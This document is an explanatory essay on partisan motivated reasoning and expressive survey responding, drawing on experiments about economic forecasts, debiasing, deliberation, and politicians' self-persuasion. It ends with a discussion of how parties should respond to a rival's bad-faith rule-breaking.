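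Some people say things they can see are false. In January 2017 Trump's press secretary claimed that the crowd at Trump's inauguration was the largest ever. Within days, Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed 1,388 Americans photographs of the crowds at Trump's inauguration and Obama's in 2009, without saying which was which. They asked half of them only which photograph showed more people. In *This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration* (2017), they report that 15 per cent of the Trump voters in that half chose the emptier one, compared with 2 per cent of Clinton voters and 3 per cent of non-voters.

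If the 3 per cent represents ordinary carelessness, about 12 in every 100 Trump voters gave an answer they knew was wrong. That is good evidence of deliberate misreporting, because comparing the two pictures takes no background knowledge. But 85 per cent of Trump voters answered correctly, and we can learn little from the result about claims that people cannot check by looking. Schaffner and Luks published the experiment as *Misinformation or Expressive Responding?* (2018). Robert Ross and Neil Levy later repeated it and found a smaller effect.

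### Economic forecasts after Trump's return

Trump's second term gave researchers another chance to test whether partisans believe what they say, because Democrats and Republicans swapped their views of the economy within months. In April and May 2025, Matthew Graham asked more than 2,800 Americans to predict official figures for growth, unemployment and inflation that the government had not yet released. Dolan (2025), in *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*, reports that Republicans were 0.44 standard deviations more optimistic than Democrats. The gap was 0.38 among people who could win $2 for a correct prediction, and the difference between the two gaps could easily be due to chance.

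*When Talk Isn't Cheap* (Rholes and Wabitsch, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about inflation. Among people not paid for accuracy, Democrats' average forecast rose from 1.7 per cent in September 2024 to 11.6 per cent in March 2025, while Republicans' fell from 6 per cent to minus 2 per cent. Offering up to $10 for an accurate forecast reduced the gap between the parties by about 70 per cent.

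Both studies recruited people through the same survey company at about the same time. Their results may conflict because respondents in Rholes and Wabitsch's study gave more extreme answers without payment. Few Republicans can have seriously expected prices to fall, and payment may reduce that kind of exaggeration more than it reduces ordinary disagreement. Rholes and Wabitsch attribute most of the gap to "cheap talk", but their payments could also have made people think harder.

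Graham has also reanalysed 44 studies of expressive responding, covering 242 questions. *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias*, a summary of his 2026 article, reports that treatments like these reduce the measured gap between the parties by about 25 per cent on average. Some treatments are probably too weak to remove all the cheerleading, so the true share may be higher. Strong partisans were no more prone to it than weak ones, which is odd if the motive is loyalty. On this evidence, partisans believe most of what they tell pollsters, though the share varies widely by topic. None of these experiments tested politicians, who have much more to gain from saying things they don't believe.

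### Caplan's argument for rational irrationality

If partisans believe most of what they say, and some of it is biased, the bias might still serve them well. The economist Bryan Caplan calls this rational irrationality. An older theory, rational ignorance, holds that voters don't bother to learn about politics because learning takes time and one vote changes nothing. But people who know that they are ignorant should be unsure of themselves. Caplan (2001), in *Rational Ignorance versus Rational Irrationality*, set out to explain why political beliefs are so often both biased and certain. His argument, applied to partisans, has four premises:

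- One vote almost never decides an election.
- A voter therefore pays almost nothing for a mistaken political belief.
- Loyal beliefs bring her comfort, or standing among her friends.
- People indulge in more bias when it costs them less.

A voter can therefore serve her own goals by believing what suits her side, which makes her instrumentally rational but epistemically irrational.

The chance of casting a decisive vote is small enough to make the first two premises plausible. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, put it at 1 in 60 million for the average American voter in the 2008 presidential election, and about 1 in 10 million in the states where a vote mattered most. Suppose that the worse candidate would cost each American $600 over four years, and that bias leads a voter to choose that candidate. Her expected loss is:

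$600 × 1/60,000,000 = $0.00001

Her expected loss is a thousandth of a cent. It would be only six hundredths of a cent even if her chance of casting the deciding vote were 1 in a million, as Gelman (2016) reported for New Hampshire and Colorado in that year's election. A pleasant evening with friends who share her views is worth far more.

The calculation changes if she cares about other people. With 300 million Americans, the worse candidate would cost the country $180 billion, so a 1 in 60 million chance of causing that loss amounts to an expected loss of $3,000. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024) that, unless an election is a foregone conclusion, the chance of casting the decisive vote can't be much lower than 1 divided by the number of voters. The total benefit of a better result grows with the number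 of people it affects, so a larger electorate does not make a vote less valuable to someone who votes for the public good.

A voter who weighted each stranger's welfare at a thousandth of her own would still lose about $3 by her own standards, far more than a thousandth of a cent. Caplan's conclusion therefore holds best for people who care mostly about themselves. Many voters would say they vote for the good of the country. If they mean it, their bias works against that goal, even though they will never notice the loss.

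In a short statement for the History News Network, Caplan compares biased beliefs to pollution, because each voter enjoys holding her own, but everyone has to live with the bad policies that follow.

There is better evidence that bias brings partisans social standing than that it brings them comfort. Elizabeth Connors asked partisans how a member of their party would answer questions about the 2020 election to impress fellow partisans, and they gave the party line. A Democrat who expects 11 per cent inflation under Trump can't find that very comforting, though it may help her fit in with other Democrats or justify her anger at Republicans.

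### Can people choose how biased to be?

Caplan's argument requires only that people check their political beliefs less carefully when mistakes have little consequence for them, without necessarily deciding to. It does not require that people can believe things at will. Nobody can simply decide to believe that Paris is in Spain, however much money they are offered. If Caplan is right, people should be less biased when their mistakes have greater consequences for them.

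Caplan, in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* on Bet On It, welcomed Bullock's experiments as evidence for this, but they fit his theory less well than he suggests. Bullock and colleagues argued that many people had been misreporting their beliefs. If so, payment changed what people said without changing what they believed. Payment also did not make the participants more accurate, as Malka and Adelman point out.

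An experiment by Andrea Robbett and Peter Hans Matthews comes closer to testing Caplan's idea. They paid some people for answering political questions correctly themselves, and others if a majority of their group answered correctly. The gap between Democrats and Republicans was about 5 points when people decided for themselves and about 13 when they voted in a group. People were more partisan when their own answer was less likely to affect their pay, as Caplan would predict. But they may have known the right answer and supported their party anyway because their vote was unlikely to affect their pay, so this too could be a change in what people said rather than what they believed.

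Other results suggest that people can choose how hard they think without much control over how biased they are. When Graham paid participants for accuracy, they spent more time on their forecasts and were more likely to look for information. But the reasoning he asked them to write down was no more balanced than that of unpaid participants, and their forecasts remained about as far apart. In one of Peterson and Iyengar's experiments, paying 25 cents for a correct answer reduced the gap on divisive questions by 9 points, while paying a dollar reduced it by 6. If people were weighing bias against money, the larger payment should have reduced the gap more.

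COVID is a harder case for Caplan, because people who are wrong about an infectious disease can get sick. His theory predicts less bias about COVID than about the federal debt. Instead, partisans disagreed more about COVID, and their behavior differed accordingly. He could reply that the risk to most individuals was still small, or that people had heard different facts from sources they trusted.

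Biased beliefs could still benefit the people who hold them even if this premise is false. A voter who absorbed her party's views from her parents may be happier for it, although she never weighed the advantages and disadvantages. But her bias is then convenient rather than rational, because she didn't choose it.

### Why politicians may need to believe themselves

A senator has far more effect on events than a voter does, and his mistakes can get him voted out, for example if he wrongly believes that the public loves his bill. He also has to persuade people, and most of us are more convincing when we believe what we are saying.

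Suppose that believing a false claim makes a politician a better advocate and raises his chance of re-election by 3 percentage points. The belief also carries some risk of a blunder that would lower that chance by 20 points. If the risk is 10 per cent, the expected loss is 2 points, so he gains overall from believing the claim. If the risk is 20 per cent, the expected loss is 4 points, and he would do better to lie.

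By this reasoning, politicians should be most prone to deceive themselves where a mistake would harm them least. Mitch McConnell needed an accurate count of the votes for Amy Coney Barrett, but he could do without an accurate view of what the nineteenth-century precedents proved, and sincerely believing that they supported him could only have helped. In many disputes over procedural principles, a politician who misjudges the principle rarely suffers for it, as long as he knows how others will vote.

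In *Self-Persuasion* (2022), Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele used field experiments at two international debating competitions to test whether arguing for a position leads people to believe it. The organisers assign speakers at random to argue for or against a motion, so speakers on the two sides should have similar views beforehand. After the speakers had prepared their side, but before they debated, the researchers asked them about facts related to the motion and rewarded accurate answers. They also measured the speakers' attitudes, partly through donations to relevant charities, and their confidence in their side's case.

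On all three measures, speakers had shifted towards the side they were randomly assigned, and hearing the other side's arguments in the debate did not, on average, bring their views back together. The shift is striking because debaters practise arguing both sides and know that their side is chosen by chance. They were also paid for accuracy on the factual questions, so they were unlikely to be just arguing their assigned side when they answered. Little and Nunnari found a similar effect among ordinary Americans writing arguments about ballot proposals.

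The competitions don't show that the speakers who convinced themselves argued better. An earlier laboratory experiment by Schwardmann and van der Weele, *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019), gives more direct evidence. People who knew they could earn money by persuading others that they had done well on an intelligence test became more confident that they had, and this greater confidence made them more persuasive.

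A politician may therefore start out in bad faith and end up sincere. In September 2020 a Republican senator might have chosen his side and then looked for a reason to distinguish Barrett's nomination from Merrick Garland's. After repeating that reason on television for a week, he might have believed it. If politics is partly theatre, as Tushnet suggests, some politicians come to believe what they say for show. An opponent who calls such a senator a liar will be wrong about what he now believes, and the senator will take the accusation as proof of the opponent's bad faith.

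### Partisans as press secretaries

The philosopher Daniel Williams extends this idea to ordinary partisans in *The case for partisan motivated reasoning* (2023). He argues that people attached to a party want to advance its interests and to be valued by its other supporters, and that both goals give them a reason to advocate for it. Advocates do better when they believe their own case, so the wish to advocate biases how partisans look for and interpret evidence. They unknowingly become something like the party's press secretaries.

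This explains some things that a desire for comfort does not. A press secretary whose party is out of office has good reason to say the economy is collapsing, so Democrats' gloomy forecasts in 2025 are unsurprising. If the party changes its position on the filibuster, its press secretary has to defend the new one. She also needs a case that outsiders will take seriously, which limits what she can believe. That may be why most Trump voters picked the right photograph, and why bias shrank in the British experiment on prayer rooms once the researchers calculated the percentages for participants.

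One objection to Williams's account is that winning a political argument at dinner gives a voter hardly more influence on an election than casting a ballot. If the stakes are too small to make her careful about the facts, they should also be too small to make her a diligent advocate for her party. Williams can answer that the voter's reward is her friends' approval, which doesn't depend on who wins the election. If so, people who rarely discuss politics, or whose friends don't care about it, should be less biased than equally loyal partisans who argue about it all the time.

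It is also unclear how often this motive is needed to explain voters' positions, since many voters may simply trust their party and repeat what it tells them. Williams accepts that the usual replies to this objection fail, but defends his theory as a better explanation of the evidence as a whole. The debating experiments support the link his theory draws between advocacy and belief. They offer less support for its claim that merely belonging to a party makes people want to advocate for it, because the debaters had agreed to argue.

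### When biased voters let politicians misbehave

Voters' biases may do them no individual harm and still change how politicians behave. In *Motivated Reasoning and Democratic Accountability* (2022), Andrew Little, Keith Schnakenberg and Ian Turner model an election in which voters judge an incumbent partly by his performance and partly by what they would like to believe about him. In the model, motivated reasoning causes divergence, meaning that voters with different loyalties come to hold different beliefs, and desensitization, meaning that voters' opinions respond less to what the incumbent does.

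Desensitization, the weakening of voters' response to a politician's conduct, causes most of the harm. Suppose that a Republican incumbent's re-election depends on a group of swing voters, and that behaving well raises their rating of him by 10 points. The Democrat's appeal to them is equally likely to fall anywhere within a 50-point range. Behaving well then adds 10/50, or 20 percentage points, to the incumbent's chance of winning. If motivated reasoning halves the swing voters' response to his conduct, behaving well adds only 10 percentage points. An incumbent willing to give up to 15 percentage points of his chance of winning for the benefits of misbehaving would behave well in the first case and misbehave in the second.

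Suppose instead that the swing voters respond fully, while loyal Republicans rate him 30 points too high and loyal Democrats 30 points too low. If the two loyal groups are about the same size, the swing voters still decide the election, so he has as much reason to behave well as he would if nobody were biased. His record would still determine whether he kept his job, even though the country would look bitterly divided over it.

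For the same reason, judging accountability by how much an incumbent's vote share moves is risky. In the model, motivated reasoning always weakens the link between performance and vote share, but a small shift can still remove the incumbent if it is among the voters who decide the result. Little and his colleagues also show that unbiased voters with different preferences or information could produce the same patterns, so researchers can't measure motivated reasoning from election results alone.

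The reassuring case depends on swing voters being able to change the outcome. In a safe House district, only primary voters from the incumbent's own party are likely to remove him. If they overlook his misconduct because they would rather not believe it, swing voters' good judgement will not restrain him.

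## Can partisans examine their own side's case critically?

Primary voters would be a better check on their own party's politicians if they examined its arguments as critically as the other side's. Other people can see when a partisan does this, because she looks for the best case against her own side, applies the same standard to both sides, and changes her view when that standard requires it.

Partisans can do some parts of a critical examination without doing others. A senator may study his opponents' best arguments only to look for ways to answer them, much as Taber and Lodge's participants put more effort into arguing against views they disliked. Changing one's view is the hardest part to study, because a partisan who examines her side's case fairly and finds it sound has no reason to change her mind. To show that someone should have changed her mind, researchers need to know how much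 an unbiased person's view would have changed, and the same problem makes motivated reasoning hard to prove.

### What people can do alone

In the 1979 experiment on the death penalty, students judged studies by whether they liked the results. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, looked for a way to prevent this. They told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result.

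That question is a reversal test for evidence, and it reduced bias more than asking people to be fair did. Lord and his colleagues found the same in an experiment on how people test their impressions of someone's personality. Most people probably think they are already being fair, so telling them to be fair gives them nothing new to do. Participants probably weren't just giving the researchers the answers they wanted, since the request to be fair made those answers more obvious yet reduced bias less.

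The question may not make people reason any better, though. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* notes that people who consider an opposing possibility may just average the two views, or become less certain and move towards the middle. This helps people whose views were too extreme, but a voter who is justifiably 90 per cent sure of something becomes less accurate if she averages that with her opponents' 10 per cent and ends up at 50.

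*Weakening the ideological immune system* (2023) compared three remedies for bias: considering the opposite, learning about bias, and a message about social norms. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which made it harder to report only favourable results. None of the remedies significantly reduced participants' tendency to judge welcome evidence more favourably. The message about norms did make people less inclined to choose only information they agreed with, so it may help people look for the other side's case even if it does not help them judge it fairly.

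### Deciding what a fact would mean before learning it

Another approach is to ask people what a fact would imply while it is still hypothetical. Lilley and Wheaton (2024) tried this in *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, asking 2,000 Americans about five issues each, from a set of nine that included climate change, gun control and taxes on the top 1 per cent.

UCLA Anderson Review's *Closely Held Political Beliefs Often Immune to Conflicting Information* describes the questions about crime. Participants learned that, according to the FBI, the two largest cities with Democratic mayors had 6.7 murders per 100,000 people in 2020. They then guessed the rate in the two largest cities with Republican mayors, which was 13.5. What happened next depended on the group to which Lilley and Wheaton had randomly assigned them for that issue:

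- The control group gave their opinions without learning the answer. One question was whether Democratic mayors' policies lead to more crime.
- The information group learned the answer and then gave their opinions.
- The hypothetical group said what they would think if the answer were 13.5, and if it were each of two other numbers. They learned the true figure at the end of the survey and then gave their actual opinions.

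Across the nine issues, people in the hypothetical group said that the true figure would change their opinions considerably. But people who actually learned it gave much the same answers as the control group. The gap came mostly from unwelcome facts. On murder rates, it was mainly Republicans who did not change their opinions. Democrats did not change theirs in response to other facts, such as that 26.4 per cent of the people killed in police shootings between 2015 and 2020 were black, a much lower figure than most of them had guessed.

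The design is clever because participants set their own standard. A Republican might reasonably think that murder rates in four cities reveal little about mayors' policies, but then she should have said so when the figure was hypothetical. However, people who consider three different numbers in a row may feel that their answers ought to vary, and so exaggerate how much each number would change their minds. The larger gap for unwelcome facts doesn't fully rule this out, because Lilley and Wheaton counted a fact as unwelcome to whichever side's guesses were further from it, which made unwelcome facts more surprising too. If people overestimate how much a surprise would change their minds, the same pattern could appear without any wish to protect their party.

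The hypothetical question was also a partial remedy. When people in that group learned the true figure, they mostly stood by what they had said it would imply. But each issue had two opinion questions, and on the one they had not answered hypothetically, they showed almost as much bias as people who had made no commitment. For example, a Republican who had said that a high murder rate in Republican cities would make her less critical of Democratic mayors might keep her word about the mayors, but not change her view on whether criminals need rehabilitation more than punishment. A week later, much of the bias had returned even on the question people had answered in advance, although it was still weaker there.

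The commitment therefore seems to have worked by making inconsistency awkward, not by making people more open-minded. That could still be useful for procedural principles, since a politician can say what he would do in a situation before he knows which party will be in it. But survey participants lose nothing by keeping their word. Lindsey Graham had committed himself on tape on exactly the question that arose in 2020, but he changed his answer anyway.

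### Learning whom to trust

People often rely on party to judge which sources are accurate. In three experiments, *Facts Over Partisanship* (2025) tested whether they could learn not to. Participants repeatedly received messages from sources on both sides, with feedback showing which sources were reliable. At first they relied more on their own side's sources, especially if they strongly preferred their own party. With experience, this bias shrank or reversed, and supporters of both parties came to rely on accurate sources from either side. They learned just as well when the messages were political and when they weren't paid for accuracy, so most of them seem to have wanted the truth.

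Partisans learned less well when it was harder to tell how reliable a source was. Bayes' rule shows why this matters. Suppose a Democrat thinks a Democratic commentator is either reliable, and right three times out of four, or unreliable, and right one time out of four. She puts the odds at 4 to 1 that he is reliable. An unreliable commentator is three times as likely to make a mistake, so each clear mistake should divide her odds by 3. After two mistakes the odds are 4 to 9, and she should think he is probably unreliable.

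Now suppose she learns of his mistakes from fact-checkers who are themselves right only 60 per cent of the time. The chance that they report a mistake is:

Reliable commentator: 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.45

Unreliable commentator: 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.55

Each reported mistake now multiplies her odds by only 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. She would need to hear of seven in a row before concluding that he was probably unreliable. Some political claims, such as forecasts of inflation, get clear feedback, but claims about procedural principles get almost none, because no official statistic can settle whether the Senate should have considered Merrick Garland's nomination.

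### Judging other people's arguments

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber expect little self-criticism from people reasoning alone. In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), they argue that human reasoning evolved for exchanging arguments. A one-sided case helps a speaker persuade, and she need not check it carefully because her listeners will object if it is weak. Listeners need to avoid being misled, but they also gain by accepting good arguments. Mercier and Sperber therefore predict that people will judge other people's arguments more carefully than their own.

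Mercier and several colleagues tested this in 2016 by asking people to solve reasoning problems and explain their answers. Participants then judged arguments presented as other people's, one of which was their own. More than half of those who did not notice this rejected the argument they had given a few minutes earlier. They were more likely to reject it if their answer had been wrong, so they were not just being contrary.

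Politics is a harder test, because other people's arguments come from allies as well as opponents. Partisans tend to be strict with opponents and lenient with allies, so a tough critic of other people's arguments is not necessarily a fair one. The reasoning problems also had answers that people could verify once someone explained them, and participants had no loyalty to any particular answer. Some psychologists doubt the evolutionary explanation. People may check their own arguments less because they already have an answer and see no reason to keep working.

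Mercier and Sperber can accept some of these limits. They expect discussion to improve reasoning only when group members disagree but all want the right answer. When everyone agrees, members give one another more reasons for what they already think, and nobody has much incentive to look for flaws.

### Mixed and like-minded groups

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes America in One Room, an event that brought 526 registered voters with differing views to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. The research organisation NORC had recruited them as a representative sample. They discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in moderated groups of about 13, and questioned experts with opposing views. Their briefing papers gave the strongest evidence for and against each of 47 proposals,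 and a committee whose members also disagreed had checked the papers for balance. Nobody asked the groups to agree, and participants gave their final opinions in confidential questionnaires. A control group of 844 people answered almost the same questions but did not attend.

*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports that Democrats and Republicans started far apart on 26 of the proposals, with at least 15 per cent of each party at opposite ends of the scale. By the end of the weekend, the parties had moved significantly closer on 20 of these. Republican support for the most hardline immigration proposals fell by as much as 40 percentage points, and so did Democratic support for the most ambitious plans to redistribute wealth. The control group hardly changed.

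Participants who moved towards the other party may have done so out of friendliness after a weekend together, rather than through self-criticism. But they answered in private, and they did not all just move towards the majority's politics. The table shows their average positions on the 26 proposals, from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

| | Before | End of weekend | July 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
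| **Immigration** | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| **Foreign policy** | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| **Health care** | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| **Environment** | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| **Economy** | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |

Participants moved left on four topics and right on the economy, which suggests that they responded to the arguments on each topic. Most of these changes had disappeared ten months later. After allowing for changes in the control group, Fishkin and colleagues found no clear lasting effect on policy opinions. Participants did vote differently from the control group in 2020. The researchers attribute this to greater engagement with politics, but more engaged voters are not necessarily more critical of their own party.

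An experiment in Colorado in 2005 had the opposite result. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie recruited about 60 people from Boulder, a liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a conservative one. They put liberals and conservatives in separate groups of about six to discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. After the discussions, the liberals had become more liberal and the conservatives more conservative, even in their anonymous answers. Disagreement within each group had also shrunk.

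| | America in One Room | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| **Members of each group** | People with different politics | People with similar politics |
| **Moderators** | Yes | No |
| **Balanced briefing** | Yes | No |
| **Task** | Discuss, then answer privately | Try to reach a group decision |

People can reasonably become more confident after talking to others who agree with them. Suppose each of six people has seen a different piece of evidence that is twice as likely if a policy works as if it doesn't. If they started from even odds, each should now be 67 per cent confident that it works. If they pool their evidence, the odds rise to 2⁶, or 64 to 1, and all six should be 98 per cent confident. But if all six read the same article, they have only one piece of evidence between them and should stay at 67 per cent. People from the same city with the same politics have probably heard many of the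 same arguments. The researchers had also chosen them because they would agree, so their agreement was not much evidence that they were right.

The two experiments differed in several ways, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered most. Fishkin and colleagues note that people in earlier deliberative polls who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all. This suggests that the briefing papers were not enough by themselves, but it does not separate the effect of mixed groups from that of moderators. More tests by other researchers would help, because Democracy Journal's *Can We Deliberate Please* describes deliberative polling as a practice that Fishkin invented and "more or less owned and operated". NORC's *America in One Room* reports a similar convergence after a 2021 online event on climate and energy with more than 900 participants, so meeting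 in person does not seem essential.

### Evidence among rivals

Moderators kept the discussions in Dallas civil, but people usually hear about politics from partisans attacking each other. In *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts*, Kim (2025) tested how much this hostility matters in two experiments on the Affordable Care Act, Obama's health care law, with a total of 6,020 Americans.

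In the first, 1,514 people read an article claiming that the law was slowing the growth of health costs, an article claiming the reverse, or one on an unrelated subject. Kim chose costs because Democrats and Republicans considered them equally important, so different values were unlikely to explain any difference in their reactions. Democrats and Republicans both moved toward the evidence, even when it was unwelcome. On average, the articles narrowed the gap between the parties' attitudes to the law by about 4 percentage points. Strong evidence changed opinions more than weak evidence, but weak evidence did not make people more biased. Most of the effects had faded within 80 days, and people forgot welcome facts as readily as unwelcome ones.

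In the second experiment, 4,506 people began with a writing task. Some partisans wrote about why they were dissatisfied with their own party, while others wrote about why they preferred it and disliked the other one. They then read an article about the law or, in the control group, about Greek debt. Half the articles about the law included insults, such as calling Republicans in Washington "idiotic". The setting was calm for people who criticised their own party and read a polite article, and hostile for everyone else who read about the law. The table shows how many percentage points the evidence moved attitudes towards the law in the direction it supported.

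| | Calm setting | Hostile setting |
|---|---|---|
| **Welcome evidence** | 4 | 7 |
| **Unwelcome evidence** | 6 | 3 |

The same evidence pushed the parties about 5 points further apart on average in hostile settings, but brought them slightly closer together in the calm setting.

This is unusually good evidence of motivated reasoning, because random assignment should have given the groups the same values and prior beliefs. Part of the result has an innocent explanation, since an insulting writer may deserve less trust, but that cannot explain the results among people who read the polite articles. Polite evidence for the law raised Republicans' opinion of it by 6 points if they had just criticised their own party, but had no effect if they had just criticised the Democrats.

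The calm group had written down what was wrong with their own party, and this self-criticism may have made them more open than usual. Kim did not include a group that skipped the writing task, so the second experiment can't separate the effect of self-criticism from that of hostility. People in the first experiment also accepted unwelcome evidence, without any such task, so hostility probably explains much of the difference. Still, the writing exercise takes only a few minutes and might be worth testing on its own.

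In these two experiments, Kim recruited participants from an online labour market and tested evidence about only one law. He did not follow up with participants in the second experiment, so the extra disagreement may have faded as quickly as the persuasion did in the first. His results still help explain why partisans can seem reasonable in one study and closed-minded in another. They also give politicians a motive to be rude, because a leader who expects the facts to embarrass his party can lead his supporters to resist those facts by first making them angry at the other side.

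### Having to justify an opinion

Rivalry could also improve people's thinking if they expected someone to challenge them. In 1983 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked people for their thoughts on issues such as affirmative action and the death penalty. Some expected to justify their views to another person. Those who knew that the person was liberal or conservative shifted their opinions towards that person's. Those who didn't know the person's views thought about the issues in a more complex way and acknowledged more of the arguments on each side.

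Tetlock and other colleagues found in 1989 that people were more likely to defend opinions they had already stated if they learned only afterwards that they would have to justify them. In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability encourages self-criticism only when people learn of it before they commit themselves, don't know what the audience thinks, and believe that the audience is well informed and cares about accuracy.

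Politicians rarely work under those conditions, because they usually know what their primary voters think and have often taken a public position years earlier. Experiments by Julian Christensen and Donald Moynihan in Denmark suggest that this makes a difference. Politicians and ordinary citizens both interpreted policy information in line with their existing attitudes, but when politicians had to justify their interpretations, they relied more on those attitudes and less on the information. Long practice at defending positions may have taught them to respond to a request for reasons by trying to win an argument.

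### Politicians and expert evidence

Other studies of officials are more encouraging. Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, gave local and state policymakers across the United States established expert findings on three policy debates, including rent control. Some findings were more welcome to Republicans and others to Democrats. Lee compared officials who had seen the findings with others who had not, and also compared the same officials' views before and after. Officials who saw the findings shifted their beliefs and policy preferences toward the evidence, whether or not it suited their party. Hicks, Bondi and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, reran Lee's analysis and got nearly identical results. This makes a calculation error unlikely, but they did not repeat the experiment with new officials.

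Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* describes an experiment in which Daniel Bergan and his colleagues showed 232 elected local officials real evidence about policies that conservatives or liberals tend to favour. Strong evidence, from several large studies, raised support for a policy by about one point on a seven-point scale. Weak evidence, such as a news story about one small programme, barely changed it. Ideology had no consistent effect on how officials rated the evidence. Conservatives were less persuaded than others by strong evidence for giving cash to people on low incomes. On rent control, they differed from others only when the evidence was weak, and they found it more convincing.

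In 2019 Martin Baekgaard and colleagues reported contrary results from experiments with 954 Danish politicians. The politicians' prior attitudes biased how they interpreted information about public services, and giving them more evidence increased the influence of those attitudes. One possible reason for the conflict is that Lee presented findings on which experts had largely agreed, whereas the Danish politicians had to interpret figures for themselves and could misread those they found unwelcome.

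The American studies may also overstate how open officials are to evidence. Officials who agree to take a survey about evidence are probably more interested in it than their colleagues, and local policies attract less partisan pressure than a Supreme Court nomination. *More Accurate, But No Less Polarized* (Lee, Nyhan and colleagues, 2021) found that government officials had more accurate factual beliefs than the public but were just as divided by party. Officials can learn from evidence researchers give them and still disagree about the facts, perhaps because they usually get their information from their own side. Experts have also studied rent control for decades, but there is no comparable body of findings on whether a party should abolish the filibuster.

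### Changing one's mind in public

Adam Zelizer's research comes closer to real political behaviour than surveys do, since an official can change her survey answer without her party noticing. He briefed state legislators on pending bills, and those who attended became more likely to co-sponsor the bills, according to the Niskanen Center. The information also spread to legislators who shared an office with attendees. Co-sponsoring is a public act, so the briefings changed more than private opinions. But legislators can often co-sponsor a bill without opposing their party, in which case they risk little.

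When it would cost her something, she may have good reason to keep quiet. Suppose a briefing convinces a Republican legislator that a Democratic bill would do good that she values at 10. Her vote has a 1 in 20 chance of deciding whether it passes, and supporting it would cost her 2 by making a primary challenge more likely. Her expected gain from voting for the bill is:

10 × 1/20 − 2 = −1.5

She will vote against a bill she now thinks is good. An observer who judged her by her vote would wrongly conclude that the evidence hadn't persuaded her. If enough colleagues joined her to give her vote a 1 in 2 chance of being decisive, her expected gain would be 3, and she would support the bill. But each of them may be waiting for the others to speak first. The Republican senators who, according to Kevin Cramer, privately wanted to keep the filibuster could be in this position.

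Fishkin and colleagues argue that elected representatives get little chance to judge an issue on its merits because they face pressure from party leaders and the threat of a primary challenge. Their participants in Dallas had no voters to answer to. A confidential vote would give legislators some of the same freedom, but it would also keep voters from knowing how their representatives voted.

Private self-criticism can still influence what a party does if legislators use it in closed negotiations. But voters can be sure of that self-criticism only when a politician publicly acts against her party's wishes, as some Indiana Republicans did when they voted against a new congressional map.

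## How should a party respond to bad faith?

A party that has examined its own case honestly may still face a rival that breaks rules in bad faith. If the party holds back, the rival may break them again, but retaliating may start a feud over an unintended breach.

### The case for restraint

Ingham's argument about forbearance gives a party a reason for restraint even if its rival shows none. In his view, acts of doubtful legitimacy make citizens suspicious of one another's motives, and so less likely to resist together if a leader later cancels an election.

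Suppose that 80 of every 100 supporters of the governing party would defend democracy against their own leaders, and that Maria, who supports the opposition, knows this. The government then does something whose legality is honestly debatable. Half of the 80 accept it, as do the 20 who would accept anything, so Maria sees 60 accept it. If she knows how debatable it was, she expected 60 to accept it, and her opinion of them stays the same.

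But suppose the act looks so plainly wrong to her that she thinks only one in ten sincere defenders of democracy could accept it. She would then have expected 28 people to accept it, not 60. To explain the extra 32, she has to conclude that only about 44 in 100 would defend democracy. If she would join a protest only when she could count on at least half of them, she will now stay at home when the government cancels an election.

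Ingham's argument therefore depends on people underestimating how often honest people disagree. The experiments on the subversion dilemma make this plausible, since partisans greatly overestimated their opponents' willingness to break democratic norms. But the idea that one disputed act weakens resistance years later is still a conjecture, which Ingham suggests testing with survey experiments.

The Garland blockade illustrates the argument because Ingham does not assume that it broke a norm. Senate Democrats had already blocked many of George W. Bush's lower-court nominees, so people could reasonably disagree about whether the Senate was still expected to hold prompt hearings. For Ingham, that disagreement is enough to make the blockade a failure of forbearance. Hardly anyone would have doubted Mitch McConnell's right to hold hearings.

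Other considerations can outweigh this reason for restraint. Barack Obama's DACA programme gave protection from deportation to people brought to the country illegally as children. Its legality was doubtful, but Ingham thinks the benefit to those people may have been worth some loss of trust. Restraint can also harm democracy. If senators abolished the filibuster by a disputed manoeuvre, their supporters and opponents would become more suspicious of each other, but abolition might also end the gridlock that helps anti-democratic politicians win votes.

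Ingham uses the term "Democrat's Dilemma" for a kind of conflict that can face anyone who supports democracy. Suppose an opposition candidate illegally pressures an election official to change a result. If prosecutors charge him, many of his supporters will believe the government is persecuting an opponent, and will lose some trust in fellow citizens who approve of the charges. If prosecutors let him go, other candidates may try the same thing. Sometimes the public disputes the legitimacy of both choices, so neither counts as forbearance.

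The political scientist Andreas Schedler recommends a middle course between automatic retaliation and passive endurance, starting with ordinary democratic means such as courts and elections. But Ingham's prosecutor is using ordinary means and still faces the dilemma, because the public does not agree that a breach occurred.

Waiting for agreement is also risky. In *Countering Illiberalism in Liberal Democracies*, Capoccia (2026) argues that defenders of democracy have the most options early, when the threat is hardest to recognise. By the time everyone can see it, the government may already have taken over the courts or the election authority.

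### The case for answering in kind

As in the repeated game, a rival that expects no retaliation has less reason to hold back. Retaliation can also restore balance when it comes too late to deter. If one state redraws its map to take five House seats from Democrats and another redraws its map to give five back, the House as a whole may represent the country about as well as before, although many voters in both states are worse represented.

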